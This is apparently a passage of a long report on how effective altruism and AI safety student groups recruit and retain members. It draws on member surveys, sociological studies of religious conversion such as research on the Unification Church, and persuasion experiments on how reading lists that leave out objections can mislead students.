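Harvard's EA group ran a very small survey in spring 2022. An organiser was slightly worried that the cost of a free retreat might put guests off, so they added an anonymous question to the feedback form asking guests to rate from 1 to 10 how uncomfortable the spending had made them. Eighteen guests answered. The mean was 3.1, the most common answer was 1 and the highest was 9. Nobody proposed spending less at the next retreat, and several people suggested things that would have cost more.

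The organiser thought it perhaps more likely than not that the guest who answered 9 had read the scale backwards. If that guest meant 2, the mean falls to about 2.7. The larger problem, as the organiser acknowledged, is that everyone who answered had accepted an all-expenses-paid weekend. A student who thought the trip extravagant could have declined, and would never have seen the form. The question also measures only discomfort, whereas Rosenfeld worried that money makes doubt harder. A guest who was delighted with the house and the food may be more exposed to that effect than one who felt awkward.

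### Students at New York University

The best evidence on students outside the movement comes from *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* (2022), which surveyed 1,045 students at New York University (NYU) online and analysed the answers of 938. When asked whether they had heard of "the school of thought Effective Altruism", 41% said yes. The survey then asked everyone who had said yes or wasn't sure to explain it, and only 7.4% of the whole sample clearly could. Many of the others who said yes had probably just recognised the two words. American adults also overclaim. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports that about 16% say they have heard of EA, but only 3% seem to have done so after further checks, and about 1% pass a stricter test.

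Next, the NYU students read a one-page introduction to EA's principles. A quarter rated their agreement 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. The researchers classed 8.8% of the sample as very sympathetic, meaning that they agreed, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two traits that seem to predict involvement. Only 14.5% of this group already knew what EA was. The researchers estimated that about 3,800 NYU students would like the ideas but didn't know of them.

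The main bias is that students can agree with a page of text without committing to anything. About 63% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, a figure the researchers called completely implausible. About 250 students said they were interested in signing up for a newsletter, but only 22 clicked the link, and CEA found two new subscribers with NYU addresses in that period.

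One commenter estimated how much this gap matters. If 5% of very sympathetic students at 40 leading English-speaking universities would take major action, there are about 8,000 potential highly engaged EAs under 30, and the movement has reached about one in eight. If fewer than 1% would, it has already reached most of them. The survey is therefore a weak argument for recruiting harder, although its title suggests otherwise.

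Students were less keen on AI. After reading that some experts think uncontrolled AI poses the biggest risk of human extinction, they rated the argument for working on it 3.9 out of 7 for plausibility, just below the midpoint. Of seven possible career paths, reducing risk from AI interested them least. They also read an estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of going extinct this century, and their own median estimate was 15%, close to that figure. About half of them put the risk at 10% or more, yet 48% of that half did not consider reducing it a global priority. Many of them had probably repeated a number they had just read without coming to believe it, so this result doesn't show that students accept the danger and don't care. They answered before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their views on AI are probably out of date.

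The survey reveals little about students whom recruiters had put off. Of the roughly 70 students who knew what EA was, about three-quarters agreed with the introduction and only eight disagreed, but the introduction was a page of principles. Hawking's friend, who liked EA's way of thinking but felt she couldn't join without committing fully, would have scored high. The researchers say they did not design the survey to find out whether outreach drives people away. Their coding may also have hidden some of the students who were put off. Someone who had heard only that EA tricks people into signing away their income, as Hawking once had, could easily have been coded as not knowing what EA is.

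### Members who stayed

The EA Survey is a recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism, both students and non-students. The 2,078 respondents to its 2024 edition rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.11 out of 10 on average. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* describes a separate survey of members, conducted between the 2022 and 2024 editions.

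| When members answered | Mean satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.11 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2022, after FTX collapsed | 6.95 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2020 | 7.26 |

Satisfaction with the community seems to have dropped after FTX's collapse and then recovered, but the average would also rise if unhappy members left. Suppose 80 members rate the community 8 and 20 rate it 4, for a mean of 7.2. If 15 of the unhappy members leave, the mean rises to about 7.8 even if no one changes their rating.

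People who joined in 2024 were the most satisfied, at 7.55, and those who joined before 2010 were the least, at 6.25. This fits hbesceli's claim that none of the long-standing EAs he knows belongs to a local group. The newest members also had little time to become disappointed, and anyone who disliked their first meeting that year was probably not a member by the time of the survey.

People who gave AI risk higher priority were more satisfied. For global health, satisfaction was highest among people who gave the cause middling priority and lower among those who put it first. Banerjee's account of who stays in a group would predict roughly this pattern. The survey's analysts suggest that some people may give high or low scores to everything, but that would not explain why the two causes differ.

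The survey also asked members how likely they were to be involved in three years' time. In 2024, 86% thought it likely and fewer than 5% unlikely. In *EA Survey 2022*, 84% thought it likely. These are forecasts by people who hadn't left, and people are often wrong about what they will do in three years. The 2022 respondents' three years ended in 2025, so a researcher with their addresses could now check whether they stayed. No 2025 edition seems to have come out. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, which summarises the 2024 results, asked why there had been none.

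### How members first heard of EA

In the 2024 EA survey, 17.9% of respondents had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Local and university groups accounted for about 8%. In *EA Survey 2022*, the share was higher for personal contacts (22.6%) and lower for 80,000 Hours (13.5%). Groups mattered more after people had first heard of EA. In 2024, 41% of highly engaged members said an EA group had been important for getting involved, compared with 19% of less engaged ones.

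The analysts also read 1,196 open answers and judged that 31% of respondents first heard of EA through active outreach, such as an advertisement or a group. Another 24% came across something that EAs had made, and 45% heard of it in some other way, often from a friend. So most members did not first come to the movement through a recruiter. These figures don't show how many people recruiters approached without success.

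The results also depend on who shared the survey. About 18.5% of respondents came to it through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%. Since one mailing list can shift the results this much, the survey is unlikely to represent people who have unsubscribed from all of them.

Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. Because the survey covered people already working on these risks, it would have missed students who left an AI safety club for an unrelated career.

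### Participants in AI safety groups

There is much less survey evidence on AI safety groups, though they have grown faster. The University of British Columbia's group surveyed participants before and after its programmes, which drew more than 50 people. The founders concluded in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that participants had moved only slightly towards AI safety careers. They blamed competition for jobs, a lack of local role models and weak faculty support, among other things. This is some evidence against the fear that a reading course converts participants en masse. But people who quit halfway rarely fill in the second survey, and the founders relied partly on discussion leaders' observations.

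*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes a group at another university that ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students in a year and estimated that fewer than 20% of the students became engaged members. At least 77 students, and perhaps more than 100, therefore took all or part of a six-week course without becoming engaged members. Some will have left well informed and happy, but the organisers' estimate doesn't distinguish them from students who felt pushed.

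*AI Safety University Organizing* is closer to a survey, but it questioned organisers rather than participants. One organiser thought participants came to the heavier topics gradually because the course materials introduced those topics naturally. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and discovered that the subject was much bigger. She may have been glad of this, or felt that the group should have told her at the start.

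### Friends and passers-by

Over about a year, some ten people outside EA talked to an organiser in Boston about the mental health of their EA friends. None was willing to write about it, so the organiser merged their views, with permission, into a single voice in *Some non-EAs worry about EA's effect on mental health* (2022). These outsiders feared that some friends treated depression or anxiety as a rational response to the terrible problems they worked on, and so spent more and more time on EA as they got worse, instead of finding a therapist. They also thought EA attracted people who were already poor at expressing emotion.

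The organiser was certain that people had said these things but very unsure whether those people were right. Some of the outsiders knew only one or two EAs. Nobody asked them a fixed question, and their views are reported together, so readers can't tell whether all of them shared each worry or only two did.

In the 2024 EA Survey, about 37% of respondents said EA had improved their mental health and 14% said it had worsened it. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* suggests some reasons for the improvements, such as friends who want one another to succeed and relief at not having to work on every problem. Highly engaged members were twice as likely as others to report a decline (18% against 9%), but also more likely to report an improvement (40% against 33%). These figures give the outsiders' worry a little support but can't settle it, because the outsiders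 thought their friends didn't recognise how unwell they themselves were, and members who became ill and left would not have answered.

In a comment on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a Cambridge organiser informally counted about ten groups of passers-by who called EA a cult at a fair, overheard from the next table. The organiser later added that many of them seemed to have encountered EA before that day, though it was too long ago to confirm. If so, their remarks reflect EA's reputation in Cambridge more than anything the volunteers did at the stall. The organiser also joked that the "R rate of gossip" about EA, a term borrowed from epidemiology, had once been below 1, so that each rumour died out, but thought it was close to 1 or above it by 2022. Asking a random sample of students the same question every autumn would test this much better than counting remarks overheard at a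 fair.

### Following up everyone who came once

Former participants are the least surveyed group. Surveys go out through channels that they no longer follow, and an invitation to the EA Survey asked for people who "broadly identify with effective altruism" or were at all engaged with it. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for EAs, addressed a recent survey to EAs who care about doing their best work. A student who went to one dinner and disliked it would assume that neither survey was meant for her. Her group may have her email address, but its organisers are busy, and those whose funding depends on success stories gain nothing by collecting accounts of failure.

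A better study would start at a group's first event, with a notice on the sign-in sheet that an outside researcher will write to everyone, whatever they do next, unless they tick a box to refuse. The researcher would write after two weeks, at the end of term and a year later. The first message would reach students before they forget why they didn't return. The last would reach people who came back after a long gap, as Hawking did, and people who changed careers and now regret it.

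Everyone should get the same questions, with an open one first so that it doesn't suggest a complaint:

1. What did you do after the first event, and why?
2. Did anyone press you to agree, to commit to something or to come back?
3. Did you feel able to disagree openly?
4. What have you told your friends about the group?

The response rate matters more than the number of students. Suppose 80 students leave a group after coming to its first event. If 24 of them reply to a survey and six say that someone pressured them, the obvious estimate for all 80 is 25%. But the other 56 haven't replied, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7.5% to 77.5%. The researcher could narrow this range by picking 14 of those 56 at random and paying them well for a short phone call. If all 14 agree and five say that someone pressured them, the estimate is 20 of the 56 and 26 of all 80, or about a third. This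 estimate is still uncertain because 14 is a small sample, but it doesn't depend on people who answer emails being like people who don't.

At $10 an answer, three rounds with 100 newcomers would cost at most $3,000 before the phone calls and the researcher's time.

A third of leavers may not be an unusual figure, since students leave most clubs they try and some clubs nag students. Giving the same questionnaire to a debating society or a climate group would show whether AI safety and EA groups press people unusually hard.

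The follow-up could also annoy the people the researcher most needs to hear from. Hawking disliked groups that logged conversations without asking, and a student who left because the organisers seemed too keen may react the same way to another email. The researcher should send at most one reminder per round, show organisers only the totals and delete the addresses afterwards.

Even a good follow-up would miss students who avoided the group from the start, like the statistician who called EA a cult and, as far as Hawking knew, had never attended an event. A campus-wide survey like the one at NYU could find them by asking what they had heard about the group and from whom, and keeping the inaccurate answers.

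## Belonging and status: comparison with studies of religious and political recruitment

The passers-by who called EA a cult at the Cambridge fair may have known very little about it. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC what they thought of various religious movements, including one that did not exist. According to Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, one in ten claimed to have heard of the invented cult and over a quarter disliked it. The charge is more useful if it means that campus groups recruit the way the movements studied by sociologists do, because that can be checked.

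### Friends before beliefs

The best-known model of religious conversion comes from Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*. They studied a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. They disguised its name, but it was an early branch of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders call Moonies. It had 21 converts by mid-1963. In the model, a convert:

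1. feels a lasting gap between her life and the life she wants;
2. tends to look for religious solutions to problems;
3. has searched among religions without settling on one;
4. meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of her studies;
5. becomes attached to at least one member;
6. has few close ties outside the group, or none strong enough to hold her back;
7. has daily contact with committed members.

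Lofland and Stark pictured these conditions as a funnel that narrows from all Americans to a handful. Someone who met the first six would say she believed. Daily contact with members then led most believers to give the group their money and spare time, so members worked hard to get them to move into shared houses.

Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". In the group they studied, attachment often came before belief. One graduate student entrusted his life to the group's leader some weeks before he could reconcile her message with his intellect. A newly married student left in tears because his wife couldn't accept the group, although he still thought the message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

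Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts, and they built their model from the same cases it fits. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said he hadn't meant it for wider use. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, questioned parts of it but agreed that personal ties and intensive contact matter.

Everton's *Networks and Religion* reviews a 1980 study by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson, which found that most movements, religious or not, recruit through their members' existing ties. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, whose members had to cut their outside ties and so had no friends left to recruit. Snow also found that strangers had recruited only 18% of 330 people who joined a Buddhist movement, although it was known for approaching people in the street. Walgrave and Wouters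 (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, credit the 1980 study with starting the now common view that political movements spread mainly through personal networks. However, *Cracks in the Network Conversion Paradigm* (2012) presents several new religions in which friends were not always the main point of contact.

Mormons, protest movements and violent jihadists all recruit through friends, so recruiting this way can't be what makes a group a cult. EA may do less of it than most groups, since most of its members first heard of it in some other way. Friendship matters more after that first contact. The "self-contained social world" that Levin valued in retreats is close to Lofland and Stark's seventh condition for conversion, intensive interaction with members. Ruth, who has just arrived at university and is away from her old friends, also meets their fourth condition, being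 at a turning point in life. But so does nearly every other first-year student, and this helps the rowing club recruit as much as it helps the AI safety club.

A better test of the friendship is whether it lasts when she disagrees. If her discussion leader still invites her to lunch after she decides that AI risk is exaggerated, he wasn't using lunch to convert her. Banerjee failed this test when he followed up only with the students who had chosen AI.

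### How many people the Moonies kept

In the 1970s, frightened parents in Britain and America heard that the Unification Church had brainwashed their adult children. Some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they gave up their faith. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied whether recruits had lost the power to choose. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, interviewed a random sample of members, usually for eight hours or more, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups.

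*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend residential Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that only 4% of those who attended were full-time members two years later. Recruitment was this low even though members put heavy pressure on guests, never leaving them alone, showering them with affection, giving them no time to reflect and holding back important facts about the church. Some 18% of American members admitted that they hadn't realised whose church it was until after they joined.

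These figures rule out irresistible brainwashing, but the methods may still have had some effect. Some of Barker's critics thought 4% was remarkably high for a short workshop. They compared it with the preacher Billy Graham's mass meetings, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went home to their ordinary jobs. The people who accepted the church's invitation were probably more interested than a stadium crowd, so the comparison doesn't show how much the workshop itself achieved.

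Student groups also keep only a small minority of the people who take their courses, by their organisers' own estimates. The two retention rates are hard to compare, because an engaged student may only come to dinner on Thursdays, while a full-time Moonie sold flowers in the street for long hours. A low rate also doesn't show that a group avoids manipulation, since it may have deceived the people who left.

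Barker found no sign that converts were unusually suggestible, and many came from happy families. One of the best ways to tell converts from other people was to ask what their ideals had been when they met the church. Converts tended to choose the answer "Something", with the qualification that they hadn't known what. That answer closely fits Bob, the aimless student Hawking invented.

### Status for professing the view

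Early converts to the group Lofland and Stark studied expected high positions in God's coming kingdom. One told newcomers that those who joined early would be "in on the ground floor of something big". Core members dismissed several people who said they believed as insincere, but always accepted those who gave time, energy and money.

The rewards an AI safety group offers are more worldly. Banerjee described the approval that came with professing the right cause, and a student can also hope for introductions, a fellowship and the respect of researchers she admires. *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality*, a post from the height of the 2022 spending, warned that selecting "the best of the best" breeds elitism. It also mentioned a person who had lied about their role in a well-known university group to seek money from FTX. The group's organisers confirmed the lie.

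A commenter on the post who mentored people at an EAGx conference had expected newcomers to ask about research ideas, but many asked how to get hired at OpenAI or DeepMind, or about master's programmes at prestigious universities. The commenter found this off-putting, but allowed that they might be reading too much into the conversations. Students often ask where to apply before they know enough to discuss research, so their questions are weak evidence of their motives.

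Status distorts belief most when one institution controls who can gain status. Everton describes research on Black churches in the rural American South, which were long among the few places where Black people could gain standing in their community. In a 1979–80 national survey of Black Americans, 41% of those in the rural South attended church a few times a month, compared with 21% of those outside the South. Some scholars think many of these rural Southerners had little wish to attend and came just often enough to keep their neighbours' respect.

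Computer science students are much freer, because they can win respect and a good salary in many places that don't care what they think about extinction. The pressure is stronger on people who want to work on AI safety. A small number of organisations and one large funder supply most of the openings, and the people who review an application may already know the applicant from a workshop.

### Dependence

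A person can bear a loss of status more easily if she still has somewhere to live. Members of the group Lofland and Stark studied typically shared houses and paid their wages into a common fund. One woman kept her own flat for 11 months while members pressed her to move in. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication.

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) followed 104 people through the Unification Church's 21-day programme in the United States. After the first two days, 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined and those who dropped out late believed the doctrine equally and felt equally close to the members, but those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church. Only about nine people joined, so the result needs caution, but it fits the story of the student who left for his wife.

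Ties also affect who stays. Everton cites a study by Stark and William Bainbridge of a group that expected the end of the world. Among close relatives of its leaders, 14% left, compared with two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. The leaders' relatives may have believed more strongly to begin with, but they would also have lost more by leaving.

EA has something like this in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of its AI safety organisations are. Some people there work, live and socialise almost entirely within the movement. *Time* magazine reported in February 2023 on women who described sexual misconduct in EA, and on how the mixing of work, housing and relationships in the Bay Area made it harder to deal with. Even without misconduct, someone whose job, home and friends are mostly within the movement has much to lose by changing their mind about AI. Another commenter on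 the 2022 post wondered whether someone who had stopped believing in their cause could easily say so in public once their own job and other people's depended on it.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research is an extreme example of this. Geoff Anders founded it in 2011, and it organised some of EA's earliest conferences before turning to psychological research. Zoe Curzi, who worked there until the original organisation broke up in 2019, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* in October 2021. By her account, staff lived and socialised together and spent long sessions examining one another's minds with techniques they were still developing. She wrote that the supervisor who had recruited her told her there was good reason to think Anders was the best philosopher who had ever lived. She also described serious psychological distress that continued after she left. Other former staff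 remembered the place more favourably.

All three pressures came together there. Her friends were her colleagues, her standing depended on people who revered the founder, and her income came from the same place. A student reading group has very little of this:

| Setting | Friends | Housing | Income | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reading group | A few, among many others | The university's or her own | None from the group | A free evening and perhaps some friendships |
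| AI safety job in the Bay Area | Often mostly colleagues | Sometimes shared with colleagues | Salary or grant | A job, and perhaps a home and a social circle |
| Leverage, as Curzi described it | Mostly colleagues | Often shared | Salary | All of these, plus people who knew her private thoughts |
| Lofland and Stark's group | Fellow believers | Shared houses | Paid into a common fund | Nearly everything |

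Ruth could still move down the table one step at a time. Each step might be sensible by itself, but her outside friends would have less influence on each new decision. She would also find it hard to judge unfamiliar organisations. In the discussion after Curzi's account, someone pointed out that a newcomer who trusts the movement may mistake any confident person at a meetup for a leader, while regulars know that he has no standing. Another, who had been close to several small organisations, thought a few had related problems, though Leverage's were much more extreme.

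### Evaporative cooling

A group can also become more extreme without persuading anyone. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that some sects may become more fanatical after a prophecy fails partly because the members with the most doubts leave first, and the group loses their moderating influence. He compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain.

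Suppose six members of a club put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, an average of 26%. If the two most sceptical members leave, the average rises to 37.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. The member at 10%, who used to be near the middle, is now the most sceptical and may leave next.

Everton gives an example, unrelated to extreme beliefs, of one departure leading to another. A Black pastor in Seattle founded a church for Black and white worshippers, and it began with almost equal numbers of each. A few white members left because they felt nobody was listening to them. The remaining white members then had fewer friends in the church, and within three years fewer than ten of them were left.

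AI safety clubs are especially vulnerable to this. A student who decides that the risk is small has little reason to keep attending, whereas one who decides that malaria matters more than AI can stay in a general EA group. Yudkowsky advised groups to be careful about driving out articulate dissenters, because their presence makes milder disagreement feel normal. An organiser could go further and invite a sceptical lecturer every term.

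### Where the comparison fails

The Unification Church had a living messiah, and Sexton reports that he told followers, "I am your brain." EA and AI safety have admired figures, but nobody whose word settles a question. MacAskill and Karnofsky have both publicly criticised the movement's habits, and their readers argued with them. A dominant funder such as Coefficient Giving can still narrow what groups do, but it doesn't decide what their members may believe.

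Members also criticise the movement publicly. The 2022 post on EA culture included an objection to each of its seven recommendations. Banerjee's post drew sympathy from MacAskill and an apology from McCurdy. Some people never post their doubts on the forum, especially those whose jobs depend on agreeing with the movement.

Most students can leave a group by not turning up, and they keep their rooms, their courses and usually most of their friends. Students who have left university to work in AI safety, like Blair and Kaufman, have given up more of this protection than the members of a reading group.

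Many ordinary institutions use belonging more heavily than these clubs do. A fraternity may give a student friends, a house and introductions to employers after a trial period in which he has to prove his loyalty. A residential university gives its students housing, a social circle and often a job. Barker complained that researchers often listed the traits of a new religion without checking whether conventional institutions had them too. Critics of AI safety groups sometimes make the same mistake when they treat free dinners and close friendships as signs of a cult.

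Members of AI safety groups can face a pressure to stay that is less common in ordinary clubs such as debating societies. A student who has been told that the survival of humanity could depend on people like her, and who believes it, can feel that leaving is a moral failure even if she would not lose friends or anything else.

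## Experiments on counterarguments, and the introductory reading group

Students find it easier to leave a group if they have heard good arguments that the danger is smaller than its members believe. Most recruits first study the case for AI risk at length in an introductory course, so the reading list largely determines whether they hear those arguments. Organisers have an obvious reason to leave objections out, since each one might put off a recruit. Communication researchers have tested that fear on other topics for decades, and it is mostly wrong, as long as the speaker answers the objections.

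### What objections do to a message

A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its claim. A two-sided message also states some of the arguments against it, and may or may not answer them. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, asked whether arguing well makes persuaders less persuasive. He pooled experiments that compared the two kinds of message, and did the same for several other habits of good argument.

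| What the message does | Compared with | Experiments | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and answers them | Ignoring them | 42 | +.08 |
| Raises objections without answering them | Ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |
| States its conclusion outright | Leaving it unstated | 17 | +.10 |
| Names its sources | Leaving them out | 13 | +.07 |
| Spells out its arguments in full | Leaving steps implicit | 18 | +.14 |

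These effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of .08 would mean persuading about 54 in every 100 who read the answered objections and 46 in every 100 who read only one side. Leaving the objections unanswered would lose about five readers in every 100. Allen and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same order with 17 messages, with answered objections doing best, then one-sided messages, then unanswered objections.

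An organiser can't rely on the average result, however. Researchers have run more than 1,100 experiments on thirty choices of this kind, such as whether to tell a story or give plain facts. For 28 of them, the results vary so much that the next experiment could plausibly favour either version.

The audience probably matters too. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that one-sided messages about the war against Japan worked better on people who already agreed, and two-sided messages on people who didn't. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) reports three studies with 963 people, in which people with strong attitudes said they were more open to the other side when a message acknowledged it. The gain was in self-reported openness, not in changed minds. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports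 that two-sided corrections of misinformation have also worked especially well on people who firmly believed it, though the effect depends on the topic and format.

If students are similar, organisers who thank Hawking's Alice for her objection and carry on lose the person a proper answer would have done most to keep, since Bob, who wants the arguments to be right, would have stayed anyway.

The experiments measure how many people accepted a claim, whether or not it was true. An organiser who read O'Keefe only for recruiting advice would include the objections she could answer and drop the ones she couldn't. O'Keefe doesn't claim that every dubious tactic fails. He also notes that when people think harder about a message, strong arguments gain more of an advantage over weak ones, so a persuader with a weak case would prefer that they think less.

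### Objections as a vaccine

A recruiter could also use objections to protect a belief. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire argued that people who meet a weakened objection, together with a refutation, will resist stronger attacks later. He called this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. The objection warns people that others will attack their view, and the refutation gives them practice in defending it. Later experiments support him and suggest that the refutation need not cover every argument people will eventually hear.

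Suppose that in week three of Ruth's course, the group discusses the objection that AI can't be dangerous because someone could always switch it off, and refutes it in ten minutes. In the spring, a lecturer gives her a careful argument that the forecasts she has read depend on trends that may not continue. Ruth only half listens, because she takes it for another objection of the same sort and thinks she has already considered the other side.

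A token objection can therefore work as a persuasion device, even though it makes the course look more balanced. It fails the evidence test described earlier, because it would protect a false belief just as well as a true one. It also does badly on openness, because it would hardly work if the discussion leader said she had chosen the objection for its weakness. She may have chosen it for another reason, since weak objections are the ones volunteers hear most often at stalls and the easiest to answer.

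Researchers now use inoculation mostly against misinformation, where it can improve people's judgement. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) pools 42 studies and finds that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible, by about a third of a standard deviation, and accurate information as more credible, by a fifth. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one treatment made people slightly better at spotting false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but no better at judging the other statements, true or false. Some other recent experiments suggest that inoculation makes people more likely to call any statement false. A student affected in this way would dismiss good objections along with bad ones. The researchers in these studies also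 knew which statements were false, and organisers have no equivalent list for claims about AI.

Weak objections may make a strong one less persuasive. In an experiment in *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read one strong argument for a railway project rated the project 3.75 on average, while those who also read three weak arguments rated it 3.47. Another experiment in the same paper found no such loss, so the effect isn't reliable. The first result still gives organisers some reason to present one serious objection rather than a list of four, and to cut their own weaker arguments.

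The way a discussion leader asks questions can also sway people without giving them a reason. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people, in which researchers gave believers in homeopathy two texts. One described a few studies that seemed to support homeopathy, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, people who read the favourable studies first were more likely to reject homeopathy. Between the two texts, the researchers had asked them how far they trusted research on homeopathy. Having just said that they trusted it, they found it awkward to dismiss the second text. When the researchers left the question out of the third experiment, the order made no difference. Overall, two-sided messages did no better than one-sided ones.

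Homeopathy doesn't work, so the question moved these people towards the truth, but it would have moved them towards an error just as well. An organiser could use the same sequence on Ruth by telling her about some sceptical AI researchers, asking whether she trusts AI researchers, and then showing her a survey of researchers who are worried.

### Six arguments for, four against

An example with numbers shows how far a one-sided reading list can mislead even a student who reasons perfectly. Suppose Ruth starts the course thinking there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reading list gives her six independent arguments for the danger, and each multiplies her odds by 1.5:

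1/9 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 1.27, or a probability of 56%

There are also four equally strong arguments against, which the list omits. Each of these would divide her odds by 1.5:

1/9 × 1.5⁶ ÷ 1.5⁴ = 0.25, or a probability of 20%

Nobody has lied to her, and she has given every argument its proper weight, but her estimate is nearly three times too high.

| What Ruth reads | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
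| Six arguments for | 56% |
| Six for, and feeble versions of the four against, each dividing her odds by only 1.1 | 46% |
| Six for, and a demonstration that two of them are invalid | 36% |
| Six for, and four equally strong arguments against | 20% |

After hearing the weak objections, she is still more than twice as confident as she should be, and she now believes she has heard both sides.

Ruth could protect herself if she knew how the organisers had chosen the readings, but in practice she doesn't know how many considerations they picked from. Suppose each argument multiplies the odds by 1.5 because she would come across it 60% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. If the organisers picked their six from fifty considerations, they could have expected twenty to point to danger even if there were none. The six arguments are then almost no evidence of danger,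 and her estimate should stay close to 10%.

The numbers are invented. Real arguments about AI are also not independent, since several depend on the same assumptions about how AI systems pursue goals, and nobody knows how many good arguments there are on each side. But the distortion doesn't depend on which side is right. A course run by sceptics that left out the six arguments on the other side and kept the four on its own would take Ruth from 10% to about 2%.

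One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, thought that balance mattered much less than this. If 10% of researchers believe that AI could cause extinction, the commenter argued, the other 90% don't cancel them out, because even a 1% chance is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. But the same argument supports including the four objections. If a 20% risk is enough to justify the work, organisers give up little by letting Ruth arrive at 20%. She might still choose differently, because her estimate of the risk affects whether she leaves university this year or finishes her degree.

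### A field-builder's list of faults

The comment was a reply to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* (August 2023), in which a field-builder worried that clubs, retreats and workshops were teaching people conclusions without the reasoning. ("Epistemics" is the community's word for how well people form and test beliefs.) The writer thought organisers had more incentive to get people into the work than to check their arguments, and that many were not experts in machine learning. They might cite the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree. They might also present instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, as certain.

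The post describes how a reading group can go wrong without bad intent. Participants defer to the discussion leader, or sense that the arguments for AI risk are "supposed" to win and keep their doubts to themselves. Some skim the readings. Others notice that they are confused but accept the conclusion anyway. In Banerjee's parody of a fellowship, the leader lectures the critics, but the students in the post would reach much the same outcome with a leader who welcomed criticism, because nobody offers any.

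Most of the suggested remedies are cheap:

- Read the texts during the meeting, so that everyone has read them.
- Open the discussion by asking someone to summarise the argument, and check whether participants can argue well for it or against it.
- Invite disagreement, and then push back on it.
- Stop holding conversations with the aim of persuading people, and spend the time helping those who are already motivated.
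- Keep in touch with machine learning researchers outside AI safety, for example by attending their conferences.

The writer also recommended newer arguments that fit today's language models over those of the 2000s and 2010s, and thought the paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* more grounded than Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A commenter thought *Superintelligence* was obviously the more rigorous of the two, but conceded that comparing a book with a paper is unfair. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, said the post had missed one of the best ideas, which was for organisers to understand the arguments themselves and use only correct ones. He suggested writing an argument out in detail and looking at it sceptically, or asking someone who knows machine learning whether current systems have the property it assumes. In the numerical example, this would catch the two invalid arguments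 and bring Ruth's estimate down from 56% to 36% before she read any critics, but it wouldn't supply the four arguments against.

The post also lists reasons why epistemics may be overrated. People can perhaps do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. Some students who think it through may end up confused and do nothing. Organisers may have better uses for their time, standards may already be good enough, and alignment researchers disagree so much that it is hard to tell poor reasoning from different starting assumptions.

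The first of these is the most serious. Which testing tool a programmer should build for AI models, and whether she should build it at an AI company or elsewhere, depend on what she thinks the danger is, even if she can build a good tool without having settled the case for extinction. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on this point: "incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs which lead to useless solutions".

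### What the courses list

Several current courses handle reading much as the post advises, though they may not have taken the idea from it. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. AI Safety UCI, a group at the University of California, Irvine, mixes reading and discussion in 90-minute to two-hour sessions with dinner.

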